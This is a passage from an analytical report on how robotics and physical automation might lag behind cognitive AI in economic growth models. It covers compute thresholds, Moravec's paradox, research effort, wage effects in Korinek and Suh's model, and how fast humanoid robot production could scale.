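The largest training runs had passed this by 2025, and AI systems also see far more data than a child does. Erdil argues that they would already be superhuman if their learning algorithms were as good as the brain's. He concludes that the brain has better algorithms for at least some tasks. Its algorithms can't be better for every task, because a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer difficult questions about them.

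Erdil infers which tasks the brain is best at from how long evolution had to improve each ability and how strong the selection pressure was. Seeing, balancing and grasping are ancient abilities, and an animal that did them badly would soon have died. Animals have also communicated for a very long time, but the selection pressure was weaker because an unusually good communicator gains little if others can't understand it. Mathematics is too recent for evolution to have much improved the brain's ability to do it.

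In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expects the first human-level AI systems to make up for worse algorithms than the brain's by using more computation, both in training and in use. If AI's algorithms are furthest behind the brain's in movement, movement will need the most extra compute.

In his own forecast, however, he assumes that researchers still have to find the missing algorithm. He reasons that AI could match a person at any cognitive task if it had 10^15 FLOP per second to run on, 10^24 FLOP of training, as much data as a person sees, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. For most tasks, developers already have everything except the algorithm. He assumes that finding it could take any amount of computation up to 10^45 FLOP, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A thousandfold increase in cumulative compute by 2030 then gives about a 20%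 chance of finding it, which he halves to allow for errors in the reasoning.

On this view, the compute threshold for automating physical tasks can change. A new algorithm for controlling robot hands could lower it by several orders of magnitude in a year, or researchers could fail to find one for decades. GATE can't represent either case because it has a single measure of algorithmic efficiency for all tasks, so a more efficient way of training chatbots reduces the compute needed to automate bricklaying by the same factor.

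Erdil also suggests placing tasks roughly on the scale by how much people differ in their ability to do them. People differ far more in research mathematics than in walking, so he expects AI to master mathematics first. A reader of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Olympic gymnasts move far better than most people. Another replied that the fastest marathon takes about two hours, while an ordinary walker might need nine, or 4.5 times as long. With 4.5 times as long to think at chess, the same walker would still lose to a grandmaster. This comparison supports Erdil on walking, but it is little evidence about skilled trades, where a good plumber may be much better than an average one.

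### From a threshold to a number of years

Suppose the hardest 40% of tasks on GATE's default scale are physical, so their thresholds run from about 10^33.9 to 10^36.5 FLOP. To represent Moravec's paradox, a modeller raises each of these thresholds by 3 orders of magnitude, to between about 10^36.9 and 10^39.5 FLOP, and leaves the thresholds for cognitive tasks unchanged.

The extra delay in years is the size of the shift divided by the yearly growth of effective compute, both in OOMs.

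| Growth of effective compute | Extra delay for each physical task | Time from the last cognitive task to the last physical one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs a year | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 1 OOM a year | 3 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.4 OOMs a year | 7.5 years | 14 years |

The times in the last column are longer because the physical tasks are spread over 2.6 OOMs. Even without the shift, AI would learn the last physical task 2.6 years after the last cognitive task at 1 OOM a year, and 6.5 years after at 0.4 OOMs a year.

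After AI learns the last cognitive task, compute grows 1,000-fold without automating any new tasks. At GATE's default elasticity, output during this period could be at most about eight times its starting level, if displaced workers move freely to other tasks and capital keeps up. A fast-growing economy could spend most of the period close to that limit.

The same assumption about hands gives a lag of anywhere from one year to more than seven, depending on the rate. The slowest rate in the table is close to Davidson's longer-run estimate. The fastest might follow if AI took over AI research, in which case automating cognitive work would shorten the wait for physical automation.

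Growth could also slow just when automating physical tasks requires it. With the shift, the training run for the last physical task has to be about 11.3 OOMs larger than the largest run at the start of 2025. GATE caps the gains from better chips and algorithms at 9 OOMs, so developers would have to get the other 2.3 by spending about 200 times as much on the run. Without the shift, the run would have to be only 8.3 OOMs larger, which better chips and algorithms alone could in principle provide.

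Neither Moravec nor Erdil gives a reason to choose 3 OOMs, but GATE's own defaults suggest a similar number for some tasks. A robot that has to react immediately gets no benefit from GATE's 300-fold allowance for thinking time, so it needs a training run 300 times as large, a shift of 2.5 OOMs. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that give the robot time to think, such as deciding where to put up a shelf.

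### What the scale implies for wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also rank tasks by the compute they need, and work out what happens to wages as machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking. They cite Moravec for the view that a lack of compute limits the automation of physical work as well as thinking, and give walking on two legs over uneven ground as an example. Their results depend on whether there is a limit to how much compute a task can need.

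In the bounded case, human tasks have a maximum difficulty because the brain has finite computing power, so machines can eventually do all of them. Korinek and Suh's baseline simulation reaches full automation in 20 years, and a faster one does so in five. Output ends up growing by 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster simulation.

In the unbounded case, harder tasks always remain. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise almost as fast. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises these scenarios and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them.

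Workers earn more than machines only while there is enough work that machines can't do. Once too little of that work is left, some people have to compete with machines on automated tasks, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Adding more machines raises wages again by making human labor scarce relative to machines. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

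This is why wages can still collapse even if there is no upper limit on the compute that tasks require. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages eventually collapse if machines take over more than about 16% of the remaining tasks a year. If compute grows by 1 OOM a year, each OOM can therefore automate at most about 16% of the remaining tasks without causing a collapse. If compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, the limit is about 36% per OOM.

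Moravec's argument belongs with the bounded case. The brain that controls a plumber's hands has finite computing power, so matching it takes a finite amount of compute, and raising the requirement by three orders of magnitude only delays full automation. Human work would need some other reason to last indefinitely, such as a legal requirement or a congregation's preference for a human priest.

Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario comes closest to a physical lag. AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, perhaps because it can do cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce.

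Korinek and Suh's model can also show how long a physical lag would have to last to help workers. Suppose that 40% of the tasks people still do are physical, and that AI takes over all the others overnight. With the model's starting values, wages fall by about 64%. They begin to recover once the capital stock has grown by 17%, and return to their old level once it reaches 2.2 times its original size. If capital grew by 18% a year, full recovery would take about five years. In this example, a three-year lag would end before wages had recovered, while a lag of seven and a half years would give them time to rise well above their old level.

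The calculation assumes that workers can switch tasks without losing productivity, so a laid-off accountant can immediately lay bricks as well as a bricklayer. It also treats all capital as interchangeable. Korinek and Suh drop the second assumption in an extension about capital that suits only one task and isn't useful to build until AI can do that task. They have computer chips in mind, but the description fits robots at least as well. When AI first becomes able to lay bricks, there may be no bricklaying robots, so people continue to do the work. Wages fall as the robots arrive, until robots have replaced everyone on that task, and then rise again as more capital makes the remaining human work more valuable.

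### Is the paradox true?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would score a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then check whether tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. He thinks the pattern seems obvious only because researchers ignore most tasks. For example, noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Neither makes an interesting research project, so people remember the cases where humans and machines differ.

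In economic models, the ranking has to hold only for paid work, which removes many of these examples. But today's jobs are also a biased sample, because machines took over spinning and threshing long before they could write a letter, and the physical work that remains is what those machines couldn't do.

Erdil's version also withstands the objection better than the popular one, because it doesn't claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. Erdil thinks the two kinds of difficulty are related, but that evolution hides the relationship by making people exceptionally good at a few old skills. His view is therefore consistent with noughts and crosses being easy for both people and AI.

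Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains learned earlier, and a machine may not be able to learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill without that foundation. The reasoning programs Moravec praised worked in closed domains such as chess but failed elsewhere. If Narayanan is right, the thresholds for law and scientific research should be much higher. That would shorten the physical lag, but only by delaying the automation of office work.

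His best counterexample is computer vision, which people cited as a case of Moravec's paradox until deep learning suddenly improved it around 2012. He warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly, so the paradox offers false comfort to manual workers.

Progress in computer vision refutes the idea that evolutionarily old skills stay hard for machines, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that those skills need more compute, and may even support it. Narayanan himself says that the main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s and that the breakthrough needed graphics chips. Moravec had said in 1976 that vision needed faster computers. Someone using a threshold model in 2005 would have expected years of little progress and then a sudden large advance, which is roughly what happened.

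### When more training compute doesn't help

Moravec's forecasts for robots are a harder test of the compute version, and they did badly. In *The Universal Robot*, he expected the first general-purpose robots to arrive between 2000 and 2010, and thought a billion operations a second would be enough for them to clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune cars. By 2004, Moravec reports, the company Seegrid was building vehicles with about that much computing power on board. These vehicles could navigate by themselves but couldn't do chores such as cooking.

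Moravec's estimate of the computation needed to match the whole brain rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s, and Erdil now uses 10^15. A defender could say that Moravec's theory was right and his estimates were too low, but the theory becomes very hard to test if the estimate can be raised whenever the robots fail to appear.

A shortage of practice could also explain the delay. A person is awake for about 175,000 hours before the age of 30. A thousand robots that practised for 16 hours a day and shared what they learned would accumulate that much experience in 11 days. If their learning algorithm needed a thousand times as much experience as a person does, they would take 30 years, while a million robots would take 11 days.

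Moravec proposed that robots practice in simulation. A robot that keeps hitting its elbow on a kitchen cabinet could rehearse the recipe many times in a simulated kitchen before cooking for real. If this works well, computation can replace physical experience, and compute is the limit after all. But the simulator has to be accurate, and the force needed to turn a tap is much harder to get right than the tap's shape. Moravec thought it would take a large community of patient researchers to build good simulators.

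Employers also need robots that almost never fail. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. If every OOM of training compute halved the errors, going from 99% to 99.9% would take about 3.3 OOMs, and a higher compute threshold would be a reasonable way to represent the need for reliability. But if the errors came from a slipping gripper, more training might not reduce them.

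The robot's own computer may be too slow. GATE's default compute requirement for the hardest tasks is equivalent to about 30 H100 chips per digital worker, which a data centre can easily supply but is far too much hardware for a robot to carry. Moravec expected factories to train robot software on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, then copy the results into every robot. This helps with training, but the finished program still has to run on the smaller machine. The robot could send its camera images to a data centre and wait for instructions, though the delay could matter a great deal when it is helping someone down the stairs.

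Robots' bodies were also a constraint. The mobile robots of Moravec's day weighed hundreds of pounds, about a third of it batteries, and he thought legs used too much power for the first general-purpose robots. His remedies were lithium batteries, stronger magnets and carbon fibre, which are hardware improvements that training an AI model does not provide.

Korinek and Suh are more hopeful, and expect the large models behind recent advances to affect skilled manual jobs much as they affect cognitive ones. They cite a 2022 robotics paper by Ahn and colleagues, in which a language model chose among movements the robot had already learned. This is good evidence that better language models help robots plan, but much weaker evidence that they improve a robot's grip. A better test would be to train the same robot on the same data with ten and then a hundred times the compute. If its hands kept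 getting more reliable, a compute threshold would be a fair description of the problem.

A modeller who doubts this could give each physical task several requirements, such as enough training compute, enough practice and a good enough body, and count the task as automated only when AI meets all of them. If the compute took three years to arrive and a suitable hand took ten, doubling the growth of compute wouldn't automate the task any sooner.

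## Robotics progress as a fixed delay or as a product of automated research

A suitable robot hand could be ten years away because it needs years of testing, or because too few engineers are working on it. If testing causes the delay, a modeller can use a fixed lag, so that capable robots arrive a set number of years after AI that can do cognitive work. If a shortage of engineers causes it, AI could do much of the engineering, and the lag would shrink as AI did more research.

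### How much time automated research could save

To represent research on robots, a modeller can use the formula for technical progress from the background section:

(1/R) · dR/dt = θ · R^(−φ) · I^λ,

where R is the level of robot technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant that fits the formula to today's rate of progress. As before, φ sets how quickly advances get harder, and λ sets how much extra effort helps. GATE uses this formula only for chips and algorithms.

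If effort stays constant, R^φ rises by the same amount every year, and that amount is proportional to I^λ. Thirty times the effort therefore makes progress 30^λ times as fast, whatever the value of φ.

The documentation for GATE gives two values of λ. Epoch AI starts from 0.4, an estimate of how much extra human labour speeds up work on Stockfish, a chess program. It then multiplies this by 0.35 to allow for price effects, since part of a bigger research budget goes on higher wages, and gets 0.14. A modeller could therefore use 0.4 for an increase in the number of researchers and 0.14 for an increase in spending.

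Suppose capable robots need 15 years of research at today's level of effort, followed by four years of testing that can't be sped up. The table gives illustrative waits for capable robots, in years.

| Research effort | Research only, λ = 0.4 | Research only, λ = 0.14 | With testing, λ = 0.4 | With testing, λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 15 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| 30 times | 3.8 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 13.3 |
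| 1,000 times | 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 1 million times | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

With 30 times the effort, the research takes 3.8 years at λ = 0.4 and 9.3 years at λ = 0.14. Testing roughly doubles the 3.8-year wait. With a million times the effort and λ = 0.4, testing makes up almost all of the delay, so a model with enough automated research also ends up with a fixed delay.

AI researchers are cheap to copy, which seems to favour the higher λ. But robotics also needs motors, test rigs and technicians, and their prices would rise if every laboratory wanted 30 times as many. Chess programmers can also test a change by running thousands of games on a computer, which is much quicker than testing a robot's joints for wear. Epoch AI's range for λ, after price effects, is about 0.06 to 1. With 30 times the effort, the 15 years of research would take about 12 years at the bottom of that range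 and six months at the top.

Effort probably wouldn't jump thirtyfold all at once, either. If it doubled every year from today's level, the research would take 5.9 years at λ = 0.4 and 9.3 years at λ = 0.14.

The lag also depends on when AI arrives, because human engineers keep making progress until then. Suppose the 15 years of research began in 2026 and AI multiplies the effort by 30 in 2030. Eleven years' worth of research would remain, which would take 2.8 years at λ = 0.4 or 6.8 years at λ = 0.14. If AI arrived in 2036, only five years' worth would remain, and the lag would be 1.3 or 3.1 years. A fixed delay doesn't change with the arrival date, so one that fits a date between these two would be too short for 2030 and too long for 2036.

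### Forecasts from a few years to half a century

Estimates of when capable robots will arrive come mostly from essays and interviews. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives one of the shortest estimates in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of Situational Awareness. He argues that getting robots to work is mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, and that hundreds of millions of automated researchers would very probably solve it. He thinks robots might cause a delay of at most a few years, including time for physical tests and building the first robots.

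Aschenbrenner expects automation to raise research effort on AI about a millionfold. If the same happened in robotics, the research in the example would take at most 2.2 years at either value of λ. Testing would then make up most of the wait, so his forecast depends more on tests being short than on how capable the researchers are.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. This would seem unlikely if capable robots arrived 15 years after the AI.

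Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives a much longer estimate. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, he debates Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They consider a future in which AI runs a society by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. Lee thinks this will be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can do at a reasonable cost.

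Lee bases this view on products that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots aren't everywhere, and he doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that making the robots reliable, repairing them and paying people to look after them took up the time and the profits. Automated engineers could help with reliability and repairs, but less with regulatory approval, which he also lists as a cause of delay for self-driving cars.

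Cotra and Lee also forecast a harder milestone they call self-sufficient AI, when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Machines would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and repair each other. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

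These views come from two people who agreed to talk because they disagreed, so they can't replace a survey. The milestone requires millions of machines and a complete supply chain, so it is also a poor guide to when a robot could first do a plumber's job. Cotra's figure includes the possibility that superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines instead of ordinary robots, so her probability for the robot route alone must be lower. She also expects companies to automate physical and cognitive work at the same time. If she is right, much of the work on robots will be finished before AI can do all cognitive work, as in the 2036 example above.

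### What robots could do in 2026

How far robotics still has to go depends on how good robots already are. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for the best robot at each of 14 tasks. They left out robots that follow a script or have a human operator, which excludes most industrial robots. The table lists eight of the tasks.

| Task | Stage | Reliability | New objects or places |
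|---|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items | Commercial use | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Many kinds of item, in a space designed for the robot |
| Delivering food | Pilot schemes | High, though robots on wheels sometimes get stuck | A few small areas |
| Sorting parcels | Works in the lab | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
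| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | No robot does the whole job | New homes, for parts of the job |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Serious limits in the lab | Often low or unclear | Not shown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A person does all the screwing | Not shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear, and people do the chopping | Not shown |

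Much of this evidence comes from companies' own claims and videos, which probably overstate what the robots can do. Even so, robots clearly do best when the work hardly changes. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's robot also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, with 99% meeting the required standard. Jeans and shirts vary more than towels, and no robot yet folds the full range of household laundry commercially.

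Rivière and Denain therefore regard transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, as the main bottleneck. They think speed matters less, because a robot that takes three to ten times as long as a person can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly make up for the slowness, since a robot that is three times slower would do about 83% as much in a day as a person on an eight-hour shift, and one that is ten times slower would do 25%. A mobile robot may also have to stop to recharge, as the best four-legged ones run for only about two hours. Slowness matters less for chores at home because the owner can go out while the robot works.

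Robots have progressed much further at moving around than at handling objects. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. Thousands of autonomous trucks already haul material at mines, and underwater robots inspect pipes that would otherwise need divers. Machines are doing this kind of physical work before AI can do all cognitive work. A single delay for all physical tasks would therefore be too long for driving and could still be too short for cooking.

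Other recent reports show robots doing worse at housework. The 88% failure rate in the title of Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) comes from Stanford's latest AI Index. It is compatible with a 95% success rate on T-shirts, because laundry is one of the two household jobs that robots do best, and an average over many chores will be much lower. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most of today's humanoid robots can't do much useful work, and customers mainly want them for research or marketing.

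None of this shows how fast robots are improving, so it can't confirm or rule out the 15 years in the worked example. Self-driving cars offer a rough comparison. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict then how long reaching 99.99% would take. Waymo now has a working service but still needs years to expand it. If laundry robots are about where those cars were ten years ago, they might need another ten years of human research.

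But a mistake in folding a shirt does far less harm than a mistake in traffic. Rivière and Denain think a general household robot could find a large market at around $20,000 if it folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability. A robot that repairs gas pipes would have to be much more reliable. A fixed delay of ten years could easily be too long for laundry and too short for gas pipes, even if both robots improved at the same rate.

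Rivière and Denain's tasks would also make better forecasting questions than "capable robots". The furniture task, for example, requires a robot to assemble something like an IKEA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person takes, without having trained on that model of furniture. A modeller could ask forecasters when robots will be able to do each task and weight the answers by how much similar work people do.

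### Brains or bodies

Automated research would help robotics most if robots mainly lacked good software, as Aschenbrenner believes they do. He argues that robot hardware is well on its way to being solved, but that the software is behind because robots have nothing like the internet to learn from. He expects researchers to get around this with models already trained on images and text, practice in simulation, and better methods of learning by trial and error.

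The data gap is large. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, used to train one of Meta's Llama models with about a million recorded episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data. An episode contains much more than a token, so the ratio means little. But if each episode lasted half a minute, the collection would total about 8,300 hours, less time than a child is awake in its first two years.

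The methods that have worked so far support Aschenbrenner's view. Toyota's research institute compared a broadly trained robot model with models trained for a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and it tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model that had trained in them. More varied training seems to help robots handle unfamiliar situations, as it does with language models.

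Collecting that experience is slow, however. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that AI can't simply repeat in robotics what it does in AI research, because an automated researcher can test a language model entirely on a computer but needs expensive real-world trials to test an algorithm for robots. Google once set up a room full of robot arms that practised around the clock, but later closed it. Better simulators would help, though the article expects them to help more with planning and large movements than with fine finger control.

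One reader of the article objected that superintelligent AI wouldn't need to do this research, because it could control the robots directly. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, so a system far smarter than people should do at least as well.

If a robot can do a job only when a person steers it remotely, its body is good enough for the job but its software isn't. Physical Intelligence trains its models on recordings of a person doing a task through the robot hundreds of times, according to *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a Scientific American interview with the designer of a set of difficult robot challenges. The robot's body must therefore already be good enough for any task it learns this way.

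Cleaning robots from another company, Loki Robotics, provide similar evidence. They worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but needed remote operators for many unusual cases. Better software won't help them close a rubbish bag, though, because each robot has only one arm. This evidence is weaker for skilled trades, since companies probably choose tasks that suit the robots they have.

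Today's language models are poor at steering robots. Anthropic found that they handle objects far better when they supervise a separate model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements than when they control the arm directly. Even then, the two together do worse than the movement model alone, except on tasks it can't do by itself. Earlier supervisors ruined most of the movement model's work, but the best current ones have closed most of the gap with the movement model alone. If the trend continues, general progress in AI could provide much of the missing software without a separate research programme for robots.

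The size of the remaining lag then depends on what counts as cognitive AI. Davidson's definition includes choosing every movement of a robot's hand, so only the robot's hardware, testing and production can cause a lag. Aschenbrenner means something more like a remote office worker, and accepts that robotics might still be unsolved when AI automates AI research. His delay of a few years therefore includes time to develop robotics software that Davidson would count as finished. Adding that delay to Davidson's date for cognitive AI would count the software development time twice.

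### Touch, strength and wear

The case for a longer hardware delay rests mostly on the difficulty of matching human hands. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while *Inference Magazine* cites one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, summarises a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands. If he is right, no amount of computing could teach a robot to use those signals. An essay in Nautilus criticises Aschenbrenner on similar grounds, because video doesn't reveal all the properties of physical objects, and robots that could collect the missing data would first have to be built.

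But robots may need to rely much less on touch than people do. The designer of the robot challenges told *Scientific American* that he chose tasks such as using a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they required a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras alone, after more demonstrations. He admits he "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and vision could do.

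According to Rivière and Denain's review, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across the challenges, and took about five times as long as a person to use a key. The company did not show that this skill transfers to other locks, and the robot had probably trained on the ones in the videos. A robot can therefore sometimes turn a key without a sense of touch, but may still need one to do so reliably in an unfamiliar lock. The demonstrations also came from people steering robots, so they are weak evidence against the point in *Nautilus* that robots must exist before they can collect their own data.

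Intelligence is harder to substitute for strength in a robot hand. An average man can lift at least 20 kg in each hand. *Inference Magazine* gives limits of 9 kg for a NASA robot hand and 4 kg for a hand whose makers call it the most advanced in the world. Ordinary electric motors also get less efficient as engineers shrink them to fit a finger. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, is paying for work on artificial muscles, touch-sensitive skins and replacements for gearboxes, and much of this depends on new materials.

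AI could suggest a material or a sensor layout for a robotic hand, but someone still has to test whether it survives a month of hard use. Suppose developing a good hand takes 48 of these tests, one after another, which adds up to the four years in the worked example. Better predictions might cut the number to 12, which would take one year. AI can therefore shorten a testing delay by reducing the number of tests, even though each one still takes a month. *Inference Magazine* expects very capable AI to reduce the number of attempts but not eliminate them.

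Wear also adds to a robot's cost after the design is finished. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. It might pass every skill test and still cost too much to use. A model's measure of robot technology, R, should therefore reflect useful work per dollar over a robot's lifetime, including repairs, and not only the share of tasks a new robot can complete.

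Lee thinks cheap, durable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance by adding bigger knobs. Physical automation could then begin before anyone had built a hand as good as a person's. But replacing all those machines would also take a lot of physical work, and people would have to do much of it before the robots could help.

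## How fast robots could be built

Once engineers have a robot that does a job well and cheaply, factories still have to make enough of them. This wait is the number of doublings needed, multiplied by the robot doubling time:

lag = log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start) × doubling time.

In the background section's example, the ten doublings from a million robots to a billion took ten years. If each doubling took three years, they would take 30 years. By autumn 2026 manufacturers had probably built about 50,000 modern humanoid (human-shaped) robots, and starting from that number would add more than four doublings.

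Nobody knows how many robots an economy would need, but the time it takes the number of robots to double has a larger effect on how long the buildup takes. A robot working at human speed around the clock would cover the hours of about four full-time workers, so 250 million robots might replace a billion people. Needing a quarter as many robots saves two doublings, or six years if the number doubles every three years. Growing from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, so cutting the doubling time from three years to one saves about 20 years.

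### What factories make now

Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They also made 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months, and 570,000 robot arms, with output doubling about every eight years. Epoch AI considers the trend for four-legged robots more reliable than the one for humanoids, because it is easy to double a very small number.

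Humanoid production kept up its pace in early 2026, though estimates of the total differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research found more than 22,000 worldwide, up nearly 300% on a year earlier, or almost two doublings. Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese firms alone. Chinese firms shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in that period, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

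In October 2026, Tesla announced that it had started making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in space where it used to build two car models. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company has published neither a price nor the number built, and that the first robots will collect training data before they do any productive work. A month earlier, Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) put output at several hundred a week and reported that hands broke and suppliers couldn't keep up.

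Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants the company to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). If Tesla was making 300 a week in September 2026, it would have to double production about every two and a half months to meet that target. Customers will have to wait until late 2027 for their first robots, and Musk still names the hands, durability and AI as problems, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

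Price looks like a smaller obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 to $16,000 and a larger one for about $90,000. Musk has suggested about $20,000 for Optimus, a figure that iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* describes as unconfirmed. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. If that robot ran non-stop for three years, its hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour.

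These figures count robots sold or built, while the robot doubling time refers to robots that do useful work. Most of today's humanoids do little useful work, so sales could keep doubling every six months for several years without automating much.

### Converting car factories

Todd thinks the fastest way to mass-produce robots is to convert car factories, as governments did in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kg and half of that capacity carries over, the same factories could make nearly a billion robots a year. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled annually.

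However, weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. One reader told Todd that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because each car plant depends on a region of suppliers. The reader also said that robot joints need much more precise work than a car body, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

Epoch AI's count of parts supports a milder version of this objection. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Today's production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, though Epoch AI thinks warehouses and light manufacturing could manage with simpler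 ones.

Buildings and staff are easier to find. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant to robot production takes six to ten months.

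Past cases give some idea of how fast production can grow when the need is urgent. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber grew fastest of the cases Epoch AI collected, at 4.65-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. Tesla's target for robot production implies growth about twice as fast.

Epoch AI supposes that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. In that scenario, it thinks factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that making more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

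If they reach 10 million, about eight million humanoids would then exist, and reaching a billion would take seven more doublings. That would happen in about 2037 if each doubling took a year, or in the early 2050s if each took three.

### When robots build robots

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that people carry out the expansion without help from robots. Once robots can do all the work, only shortages of things other than workers limit growth. A million extra robots can't build much if the steelworks and power stations are already at full capacity. So output can grow no faster than the whole industrial base, from mines to robot factories, can reproduce itself. For output to grow 30% a year, that base has to double about every 2.6 years.

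Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe this feedback in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough note. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to run factories that make more robots and factories, and finally very small machines to build things, because small objects can copy themselves faster. They expect this feedback to start later and move more slowly than AI's improvement of itself, partly because making the first million robots of a new design would take years.

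Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chips and more chips. Making more chips depends on how fast factories can multiply.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the first doubling time is based on American manufacturing, which produces about half as much value in a year as its buildings and equipment are worth. If all that output became new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and they think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

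Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A humanoid that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, would do $240,000 of work a year at today's wages. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to one to two years, and saving on human designers and managers lowers it to about one. This method is weaker because wages for physical work would probably fall as robots multiplied.

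The note's main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, so if "a few" means three, the lag is about 30 years instead of 10, unless later doublings get faster.

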